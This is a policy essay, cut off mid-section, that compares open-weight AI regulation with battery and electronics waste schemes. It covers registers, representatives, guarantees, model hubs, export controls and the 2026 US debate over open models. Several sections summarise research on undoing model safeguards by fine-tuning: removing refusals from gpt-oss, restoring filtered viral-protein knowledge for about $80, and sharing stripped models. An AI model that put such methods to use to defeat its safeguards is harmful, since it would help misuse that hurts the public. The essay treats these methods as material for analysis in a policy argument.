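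Duties that a developer carries out for its own models avoid this problem. If a developer has to answer every valid report about its model, and better testing prevents 1,000 reports that would each take $500 of staff time, it keeps the full $500,000 in savings. This is a form of individual responsibility that doesn't require sorting waste by brand, provided that the person reporting the fault knows which model was involved. But staff time may cost far less than the harm people suffer, so the incentive could be as weak as Belgium's fee for laptops.

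Walls advises governments to choose the cheapest way to reduce waste and treat better design as a means to that end. This is reasonable for fridges, because a recycler can still take a badly designed fridge apart. But no one can dispose of a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it, so safety depends much more on design.

### What developers can change before release

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. It can also try to build safeguards that are hard to remove. Before it publishes the weights, it can modify the model as an attacker might and test the result.

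*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these methods. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science from the training data. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear whether filtering can help prevent hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

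Filtering material out of the training data is much harder to undo than safety training. Safety training leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas after filtering someone has to find suitable data and teach the model what it never learned. Even so, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this more work than most people are willing to do.

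### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested whether the version they were about to publish refused dangerous requests. OpenAI also tested how dangerous the model might become if someone modified it to do harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

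According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

To answer them, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2). Kimi K2 is an earlier relative of the model behind Composer 2.

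Further training almost eliminated refusals without making the model less capable. In biology, the modified model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. Further training barely improved its hacking, and neither the modified model nor o3 could break into the simulated networks without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company released it.

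Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three Chinese models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what a hostile modifier could do with them. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which supports the decision to release it. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data were limited, they gave the model fairly simple tools, and they did not try teaching it the biological material they had filtered out.

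OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biological sources when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well in biology. Halving the data is a mild form of filtering, and stricter filtering might still work. But the result shows that a developer can truthfully report having filtered its data without having made the model noticeably safer.

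Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each release is only three points more capable than the last, every developer can say that its model adds little risk, yet after ten releases open models are 30 points more capable. A regulator would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison. The study's result is a poor guide to the danger of models released in late 2026, because o3 and the three open models in the study are now old, but developers can still use its method.

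### How much does it cost to undo a safeguard?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it takes to undo the filtering of viral proteins from a model's training data. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models that learn patterns in proteins at five sizes, with and without the viral proteins. Developers of open biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open have used similar filters.

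Filtering worked as intended at first. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but remained about as good at predicting others, and the largest models lost the most. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data and recovered nearly all the lost performance. This cost at most about $80 in computing for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering used in an earlier language model experiment would cost less than $100.

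These prices do not cover the skill and data that fine-tuning requires. A person who lacks either may be unable to do it for any amount of money, but $80 would not stop anyone with the necessary knowledge.

The cost per person can be lower still, because only one person has to pay. If someone spends $80 on removing a safeguard and uploads the result, and 1,000 people download it, the cost is eight cents each. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. A safeguard therefore has to deter not just the average criminal but everyone who is able to remove it and willing to share the result.

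### Could tests set a price or an exemption?

A battery fee can reflect the true cost of recycling because a recycling plant knows what it spends on each kind of battery. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the harm people are likely to do with it, less the harm they would have done without it. A regulator would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will succeed and how much damage they will do. Existing tests measure none of these. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in dangerous work, and nobody knows how many dollars of expected harm an extra five points on them represents.

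A fee could be based on the cost of undoing a safeguard, which is already in dollars, but that cost is hard to estimate. A successful attempt shows only that the cost is no higher than what the testers spent, and someone with a better method may spend less. A failed attempt shows even less, because the testers may have chosen the wrong method. The cost also falls as computing gets cheaper, even though the published model stays the same.

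Results also depend on who does the testing. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that researchers have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 models. This makes comparisons fairer, but a fee based on a published set of tests would encourage developers to defend against those attacks and neglect others. A regulator would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly.

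If the fee depended on how much a model added to existing risks, it would also favour latecomers. The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability would pay a high fee. A second developer could then release an equally dangerous model and pay almost nothing, because the ability was already available.

Present tests are therefore too weak for a regulator to set a price in proportion to harm. They could still support a simple discount for precautions that someone can check, much as French producers pay less for a phone that works with a standard charger. The experiment by Erdmann and Walkowitz suggests that a regulator would lose little by keeping the discount simple. A developer of image models could qualify by checking its training data against lists of known abuse images, and a developer of language models by testing a maliciously fine-tuned version and letting an outside laboratory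 repeat the test.

A discount for filtering should require evidence that the filter had an effect, because OpenAI's filter apparently had none. A developer could train two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and compare them as Maiwald and colleagues did. This would cost far less than training the full model twice. The comparison would reveal a filter that did nothing, though it might understate the effect on a larger model and would not show how long the safeguard would last.

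If a regulator gives a discount by mistake, the fund loses some money. Mistakenly exempting a model from duties after release is more serious, because nobody then has to respond when the safeguards fail, and nobody can recall the weights. Test results can be good evidence that a model needs more precautions, but they are poor evidence that it needs no further attention. Developers should keep duties such as answering reports and warning users however well their models perform in tests.

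Regulators would also have to publish their criteria early. The manufacturers Tojo interviewed began changing their designs before the laws took effect because they knew the laws were coming. A developer has to filter its data before it trains the model, which may be many months before release. If it learns about the discount only when the model is ready, it will almost certainly pay the higher fee rather than retrain the model.

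## What if the producer is abroad, unknown or gone?

A duty to answer reports or warn users works only if someone can carry it out. But a model's developer may be in a country where the regulator has no power, the person who uploaded a derivative may have given only an email address, and a start-up that released a model may have closed. Waste schemes have similar trouble with missing producers, and governments have tried several remedies.

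### How waste schemes lose producers

A free rider is a producer that sells on a market without registering or paying its share. Online shopping has made this easy. A household in Lyon can order a cordless drill from a seller in Shenzhen that posts it to them, so no French importer or shop handles the drill or its battery. The European Union's Batteries Regulation counts a seller abroad as a producer if it supplies end-users directly through online orders, but it is much harder to make that seller pay than to define it as a producer. The EU's 2025 evaluation of its electronic waste rules found gaps in enforcement, particularly against online sellers, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Revision of the Waste from Electrical and Electronic Equipment (WEEE) Directive* (2026), a position paper signed by several campaign groups.

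The OECD estimated in 2019 that online free riders accounted for roughly 5–10% of all sales of electrical equipment. The share is probably far higher among listings on online marketplaces. EucoLight, an association of lighting PROs, checked LED lamps on such sites and found that most came from non-compliant sellers. These estimates are rough because free riders do not report their sales.

The other producers have to cover the free riders' share. If free riders account for 10% of sales, the whole cost falls on the remaining 90% of products, and the fee on each rises by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Free riding also makes the collection rate look higher than it is. Suppose registered producers report average sales of 1,000 tonnes a year, free riders sell another 100 tonnes, and the scheme collects 630 tonnes of waste from both groups' products. The official collection rate is 63%, but the true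 rate is 630 ÷ 1,100, or about 57%.

Insolvent firms also leave products behind. In a collective scheme, the surviving producers usually pay for the disposal of these products out of current fees. This works while people are still buying the same kind of product, but less well once they stop. For example, people kept throwing away tube televisions long after the last maker had stopped selling them, so makers of flat screens had to pay.

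Used goods also leave the country where the producer paid the EPR fee. A television sold in Hamburg may go to Accra as a working second-hand set and break down a year later. The fee stays in Germany, and someone in Ghana has to deal with the waste. Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on waste shipments, has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste, but a working television is not waste. Exporters can evade the consent requirement by describing broken equipment as used goods. The European Environmental Bureau and its co-signatories want uniform, binding tests of whether equipment works before export, and want EPR to recognise the effects of used electronics outside the EU.

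People in other countries can download a model as soon as its developer publishes it. A fund paid for by European developers could remove deepfakes for victims in Europe but not for victims in Ghana, where the same models are just as easy to download. This would be easier to correct than the television problem, because an organisation in one country can ask websites anywhere to remove a picture, but the fund's rules would need to allow claims from abroad.

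### What governments do about it

Under the Batteries Regulation, national registers show which producers have signed up. A producer that sells from another country must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the buyer's country that carries out the producer's EPR duties there. The authority can then pursue someone who cannot simply ignore its letters. However, the EU is considering whether to suspend some requirements to appoint a representative.

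Article 58(7) requires a producer that handles its own duties, or the PRO that acts for it, to provide a guarantee that covers the cost of waste management if it fails to comply, stops operating or becomes insolvent. Under Article 62(6), online platforms where consumers buy from producers must obtain each producer's registration number and a written commitment to offer only batteries that comply with the EPR rules.

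Some countries go further and make the seller or platform pay. The OECD's *Waste Management and the Circular Economy in Selected OECD Countries* lists as good practice a Czech rule that makes retailers and distributors responsible for take-back when a manufacturer or importer fails to do it. This gives retailers a reason to choose suppliers that comply. Since 2022, an online marketplace in France has had to pay its sellers' EPR fees unless it can show that the sellers pay them. In August 2025, Britain went further for electrical goods and began treating the marketplace as the producer when an overseas seller uses it.

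Platform checks seem to make firms register. Since July 2022, Germany has barred marketplaces from listing sellers that are missing from its packaging register, and the number of registered firms more than doubled that year. But on the same date Germany extended the duty to register to nearly all kinds of packaging, so many of the new entries came from firms that had not been free riders. A firm can also register and then declare only a tenth of what it sells. A better test would be to buy a sample of products from marketplace sellers before and after such a rule takes effect and check whether the sellers had declared them.

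The table applies these remedies to three kinds of missing developer.

| Remedy | Developer in another country | Anonymous uploader of a derivative | Company that has closed or ended support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Works if firms that host or buy the model check it | Shows that nobody has taken responsibility | Shows when support ended and who holds the records |
| Authorised representative | Works if the developer wants business in the country | Fails, because there is nobody to appoint one | Helps only if the mandate outlives the company |
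| Financial guarantee | Possible for companies with income there | Fails | Works if the money is set aside before release |
| Platform checks | The hub can ask for a registration number | The hub can check the files and description, or require a verified account | The hub can display a warning |
| Responsibility of the seller | The firm that hosts the model takes on duties for its own service | Same | Same |

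### Developers in other countries

Article 54 of the AI Act already requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in writing before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and say why. The representative can hand over test results but cannot repair a model, so its role is narrower than in battery law, where the representative carries out the producer's duties.

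Open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt. This leaves out many of the developers that a regulator would find hardest to reach, since a company with no office, customers or income in the EU has little reason to respond to EU regulators. Free registration with a working contact address would cost even small laboratories almost nothing and would give the AI Office a way to contact them.

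Developers that want to earn money are easier to regulate. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks, according to Just Security. Its licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a deal with Moonshot first. The newsletter Interconnected points out that deals with American companies bring Moonshot much further within the reach of American courts.

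The same licence could disqualify Moonshot from its exemption in the EU. In its guidelines, the European Commission does not treat a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Without the exemption, Moonshot would probably need a representative even if K3 were below the systemic-risk threshold.

Where the developer remains out of reach, the firm that brings the model to market can take on its duties, much as an importer does for batteries. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second firm becomes the model's provider. That firm did not train the model and may not be able to write the documentation, but it can choose a different model, as a Czech retailer can choose a different supplier.

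Companies that host open-weight models are well placed to take on some of these duties. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary that opposes export controls on models, argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. Whoever trained the model, a hosting company has logs and billing details and can close accounts. It could answer reports about its own service if the developer had no representative. US officials have reportedly considered a harsher step, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

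Duties on hosting companies would cover much of the use of the largest models but very little of the best-documented misuse, which involves sexual images. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in fast memory would take about 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, so most people will use K3 through a company that rents out computers. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on one such card at home, where no host can monitor or stop its use.

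### Model hubs as marketplaces

When a model's uploader is anonymous, the hub hosting it may be the only identifiable party. A hub resembles an online marketplace because it stores files from many people and helps strangers find them. Unlike a marketplace, it gives most models away, so it has no payment details to check and no commission from which to pay a fee. The platform duty in the Batteries Regulation covers sites where consumers make contracts with producers, so a hub that offers free downloads would probably need a separate rule.

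A hub can check an upload without knowing the uploader's real name. It can ask for the name of the parent model and compare the new files with known ones, although this comparison fails once someone has converted the weights to another format. It can also look for conflicting licences. If an uploader names Gemma 3, which carries Google's own licence terms, as the parent but offers the derivative under an Apache licence, software could flag the mismatch before the page goes live.

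Hugging Face already scans files for malware. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the site that the scanner had missed because their makers had packed the files in an unusual way. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report. Malware scans protect people who download models, but not those whom a downloader may want to harm.

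A hub can check a model's stated purpose by searching titles and tags for real people's names and sexual terms, which would probably find many of the variants that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted. But an uploader who expects a search can leave the name out and share the link in a private chat, so the hub would also have to run the model to see what it produces.

Running a short automatic test on all 3 million models would cost $15 million, assuming $5 per test. Testing only the 1.5% of repositories that receive nearly all downloads would take about 45,000 tests and cost $225,000, but it would miss a variant made to depict one schoolgirl, which may have only 12 downloads. Hubs therefore need to combine tests of popular models with searches of descriptions and quick responses to complaints.

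Complaints about models have a weak legal basis in the United States. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover the models that make these images, so a victim can have a picture removed from ten websites while the model that made it stays online. Extending the 48-hour rule to models made to produce sexual images of an identifiable person would be a modest change, because the hub would have to judge one file after a complaint rather than search millions.

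Models removed from one site often turn up on another. After Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from its payment processor, thousands of these models reappeared on Hugging Face. In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because of the country's Online Safety Act, but they could get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. People can also share models through BitTorrent, which copies files directly between users' computers. Meta's first Llama model spread this way in 2023, although Meta had given it only to approved researchers.

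A shared list of removed models would make it harder to move them to other hubs. When one hub removed a model, it could send the others a fingerprint of the file and the reason for removal, as internet companies already do with known images of child abuse. The list would catch only identical copies. It would also need an appeal process, since a mistaken entry could get a legitimate model removed from every large hub at once.

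If a hub asked every uploader for identity documents, it would drive away researchers and hobbyists, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. It could instead ask only people who upload models in a few risky categories, such as image models trained on a particular person's face, and keep their names private unless a court ordered disclosure. Someone who planned to harass a colleague might lie or go elsewhere, but many people post such models on an ordinary website because it is easy, and an identity check might deter them.

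### When the developer has closed

A developer may go out of business through insolvency, but more often it stays in business and stops working on an old model, as Runway did before it deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fixed support period addresses abandoned models but not insolvency, because a company that no longer exists cannot provide the support it promised.

A guarantee like the one in Article 58(7) could pay somebody else to carry out a developer's remaining duties. Suppose the developer has promised five years of answering reports, repeating safety tests and sending warnings, at €200,000 a year. A full guarantee would lock up €1 million, which a large company could easily set aside but a start-up with €3 million in the bank could not spare.

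Sharing the risk makes it much cheaper. If 100 developers make the same promise and four of them close each year, with two and a half years of support left on average, the annual cost is:

4 × 2.5 × €200,000 = €2 million

That is €20,000 per developer, though these numbers are invented. Many developers could close together if investors suddenly abandoned AI companies, so the fund would need a reserve. It would also need a rule against abuse, because a company could put each model in a separate subsidiary and close the subsidiary when reports began to arrive. Requiring the parent company to guarantee the promise would prevent this.

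A successor needs the developer's records as well as money, because with only the public weights it would know little more than any other user. The developer would have to deposit its test results, training records and list of known faults with a third party before release, and keep them up to date. Software companies sometimes deposit their source code this way so that customers can maintain a program if the supplier fails. The successor should also receive the list of people who asked for warnings, so the developer has to get their permission to share their details when they sign up.

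The guarantee would then pay for someone to respond to the hospital that finds a fault in year four, and perhaps for a filter that other users could install.

### Where export controls can reach

Governments that cannot regulate a foreign developer sometimes try to control what crosses the border. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that these controls have historically worked much less well for software and data than for physical goods.

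Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by Lawfare in September, that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where something has to go through a few people or organizations. Ports and customs offices are chokepoints for physical goods, but downloads do not pass through them.

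American law reflects this difficulty. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that US export rules exclude information that counts as published. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a January 2025 rule on model weights also excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The government does not currently enforce that rule. Tech Policy Press explains that open-weight models have escaped licensing because no one can practically contain them after publication.

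Controls on hosted models take effect at once, but they can be crude. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Commerce later eased the restriction. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the department had the legal power to treat access to a hosted model as an export, since the weights never left the country.

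If Commerce had sent Anthropic the same letter a day after the company published the weights, the order would not have removed them from anyone's computer. A company that wants to avoid such orders therefore has some reason to publish its weights, which is the opposite of what a government worried about dangerous models should want.

China is considering a control that applies earlier. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, the interface through which customers use a hosted model. The American order, by contrast, restricted access to models whose weights stayed in the United States. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI,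 biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

The draft's effect on open release will depend on whether posting weights on a public hub counts as deployment abroad. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed options for limiting overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including a ban on public release. Such a ban could work because there are few companies to watch and they still hold the weights. However, it would affect only future models, not the Qwen and Kimi weights that people have already downloaded.

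Governments can also restrict access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not cover model weights. It could slow a company that wants to train a new model or serve K3 to millions of people, but fine-tuning a small model to remove its refusals takes too little computing for the rule to matter.

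Just Security objects that export controls on open models would not prevent misuse at home, even if they were perfectly enforced. It adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Most of the harms that producer responsibility might help address, such as deepfakes and fraud, can be committed by people in the same country as the victim. Export controls are better suited to temporarily keeping a new and very dangerous capability from a rival state.

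### What a register could do

A battery register works because shops and platforms must refuse unregistered goods. A register of models could not stop downloads this way, but it could still help people who want to follow the rules.

Each entry could name the developer, its representative, the parent model and the date support ends, and link to test results and known faults. A hospital choosing between two models could then see that nobody had maintained one of them since 2024. A hosting company could find out whom to tell about a fault. If the developer had closed, researchers could keep adding faults to the entry, as they already do in public vulnerability databases for software whose maker no longer exists.

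Governments could also promote registration without trying to control every copy of a model. Public bodies could refuse to buy products built on unregistered models, and hosting companies above a certain size could be required to register any model whose developer had not done so. China has required advance registration of some technology transfers since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), so at least one large exporting country already collects information about some of the technology it sends abroad.

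A duty to register would make sense for original models above a compute threshold, derivatives that many people use, and any model that a company sells access to. It should not cover all of the millions of models on public hubs, because Qwen derivatives alone would add 200 entries a day, too many for an official to read. Hubs could handle the rest with their own records.

People could mistake an entry in a register for a sign of approval. A battery's registration number identifies who will pay to collect it, but does not show that the battery is safe. A model's entry should therefore list the tests that an outside laboratory has repeated, and show a blank field if there are none.

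## What would wider duties cost open release?

Developers can avoid duties on released weights by keeping the weights private. Much of the burden of wider duties may therefore fall on people who would have used the models that developers decide not to publish. Whether that burden is worth accepting depends on the benefits of open release, how much danger it adds and which developers could afford to meet the duties.

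### What people gain from open weights

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and authorised cybersecurity testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A security tester may need a model to write attack code that a hosted service would block.

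Having a copy of the weights also protects users from decisions made elsewhere. For example, the US order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also cut off customers it did not concern. A firm running downloaded weights could have kept working.

Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it and how easily its safeguards can be removed. *TamperBench* attacked 21 models, and would have had far fewer to attack if developers had offered only hosted access. Much of the evidence that open models are easy to misuse therefore depends on developers having released the weights.

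Open weights also give customers more suppliers to choose from. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that publicly supports open weights. The figure leaves out companies that run a model themselves without an API, so it probably overstates the three providers' share of all business use.

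Brookings, an American think tank, extends the point to the software around a model, called a harness, which can let the model edit files or run programs. It says the owner of a closed model will build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build one for an open model. This slightly overstates the difference, because outside firms build products on hosted models too, although the model's owner can raise its price or cut them off.

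The benefits of open release are hard to value. *Beyond the Binary*, which proposes releasing models in tiers, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so it relied on indirect signs, such as a 98% rise in open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024. Nobody can therefore say how much the public would lose if a particular developer did not publish its model.

### Publishing by mistake

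People who oppose some releases mostly accept these benefits. Their main argument is that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it. If a company holds a model back for three months and finds nothing wrong, it can still publish, and users get the model three months late. It cannot take the weights back if it finds a danger after publishing.

How much delay this justifies depends on how likely the danger is. Take a model that would bring its users $100 million of benefit a year, so that three months of testing costs them $25 million. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the tests would reveal this and prevent $5 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above:

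$25 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.5%

Tests that caught only half of all dangerous models would raise the break-even point to 1%. Someone who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 3% will want the tests either way, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will see them as a waste of three months. Nobody has measured this chance, and much of the disagreement about open weights is over how high it is.

### Marginal risk

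Supporters of open release often reply that criminals already have other tools. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If *H*₁ is the harm to expect after a release and *H*₀ is the harm to expect without it, the marginal risk is:

*H*₁ − *H*₀

The difficulty is deciding what *H*₀ includes. In 2024 a group led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that existing research had not established how much danger open models added beyond that of older technology, such as web search. Open models were then well behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

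The gap is now much smaller. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites a later Epoch AI analysis that found an average gap of about three months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

As open models improve, how much danger a new one adds depends more and more on what it is compared with. It may add little compared with a similar open model that a rival released last month, but a great deal compared with a web search. Comparing it with an equally capable closed model can mislead, because the closed model is less useful to a criminal if its host can refuse requests and close accounts. That a closed model can already do the same thing is therefore a weaker defence of a release than it sounds.

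The gap also gives defenders time. If a new closed model finds 1,000 flaws in hospital software, for example, and the software's makers can fix 150 a month, they will have fixed them all by the time an open model with the same ability appears seven months later. But 400 flaws will remain if the open model appears after only four months. So a release may come too early even if it adds little to what closed models can already do.

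Such a head start may not help defenders in every field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. If that is right, a gap of a few months would give defenders time to repair software but would be almost no help against a biological attack.

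In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert also bases the test for blocking a release on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models and other available tools. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model made catastrophic harm much easier, but thought one eventually would.

Buytaert's other condition, that blocking the release must reduce the danger, can be hard to apply. If a foreign laboratory will publish an equally capable model three months later, blocking a release delays the danger by three months, which may be worth a lot or nothing. Marginal risk is also a better guide to whether a release should be blocked than to the developer's ordinary duties afterwards. The second developer to publish a model with a given fault adds little to the danger, but it should still answer a hospital that reports the fault.

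### The dispute of summer 2026

In 2025, parts of the US government considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four:

- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access to them without a licence.
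- Two security offices considered publishing a warning about the laboratories.
- The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of them. The third would have effectively banned hosting Chinese models. The order allowed companies to host them, but nobody can guarantee that a large AI model is secure, so a cautious company would have stopped. Any duty that demands the impossible or carries unlimited liability can have the same effect on open release.

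Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions in July 2026. Axios' sources expected the government to rely on procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, rather than an outright ban. Publicly, the administration supported open weights. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). On 23 July, the United States, China and 19 other economies signed a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

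The next day the industry published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, create competition in models, chips and cloud services, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to pay for computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

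Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories to the letter in *Open letters about AI development*, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits, and thinks the worry is reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. The signatories also have money at stake. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers on which many companies run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips.

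Anthropic did not sign. In his reply of 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei thinks they would work only if China took part, which he considers possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

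Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if tests kept open rivals off the market. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules to keep others out. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Google and OpenAI, whose most advanced models are also closed, signed the letter. They gave up little by signing, but their signatures don't fit the idea that all the large closed laboratories want to eliminate open models.

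The signatories and Amodei both want models to be rigorously evaluated and harmless ones to remain open. They differ mainly on whether a developer should have to show that a model is harmless before releasing it. Amodei wants tests to establish this, while the letter calls for protections against demonstrated harms. Neither document sets out who should do what once the weights are public, which is mostly what producer responsibility deals with.

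### Limits short of a ban

The Trump administration then chose a voluntary arrangement in which companies can submit closed models for government review. The framework explicitly leaves open models alone once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government may therefore examine closed models, which their developers can still correct, more closely than open models, which nobody can recall. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, notes that by mid-October the United States had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the Entity List over distillation.

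*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A ban on hosting or buying certain models would be fairly easy to enforce because the companies are known. Enforcing a ban on possessing them would require searching private computers for files that people can rename and convert. A country with no advanced laboratory might have to depend on models hosted by foreign companies, which those companies or their governments can switch off.

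Other proposals would regulate models without banning those from any country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring all models, regardless of origin, to pass safety tests before entering the market. Brookings warns that bans invite retaliation and reduce the pressure to innovate. It compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, since most of the capable open models are now Chinese.

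In the United States, required tests might also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. A duty to answer reports after publication would probably be easier to defend than a duty to obtain a licence first.

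### Releasing models in tiers

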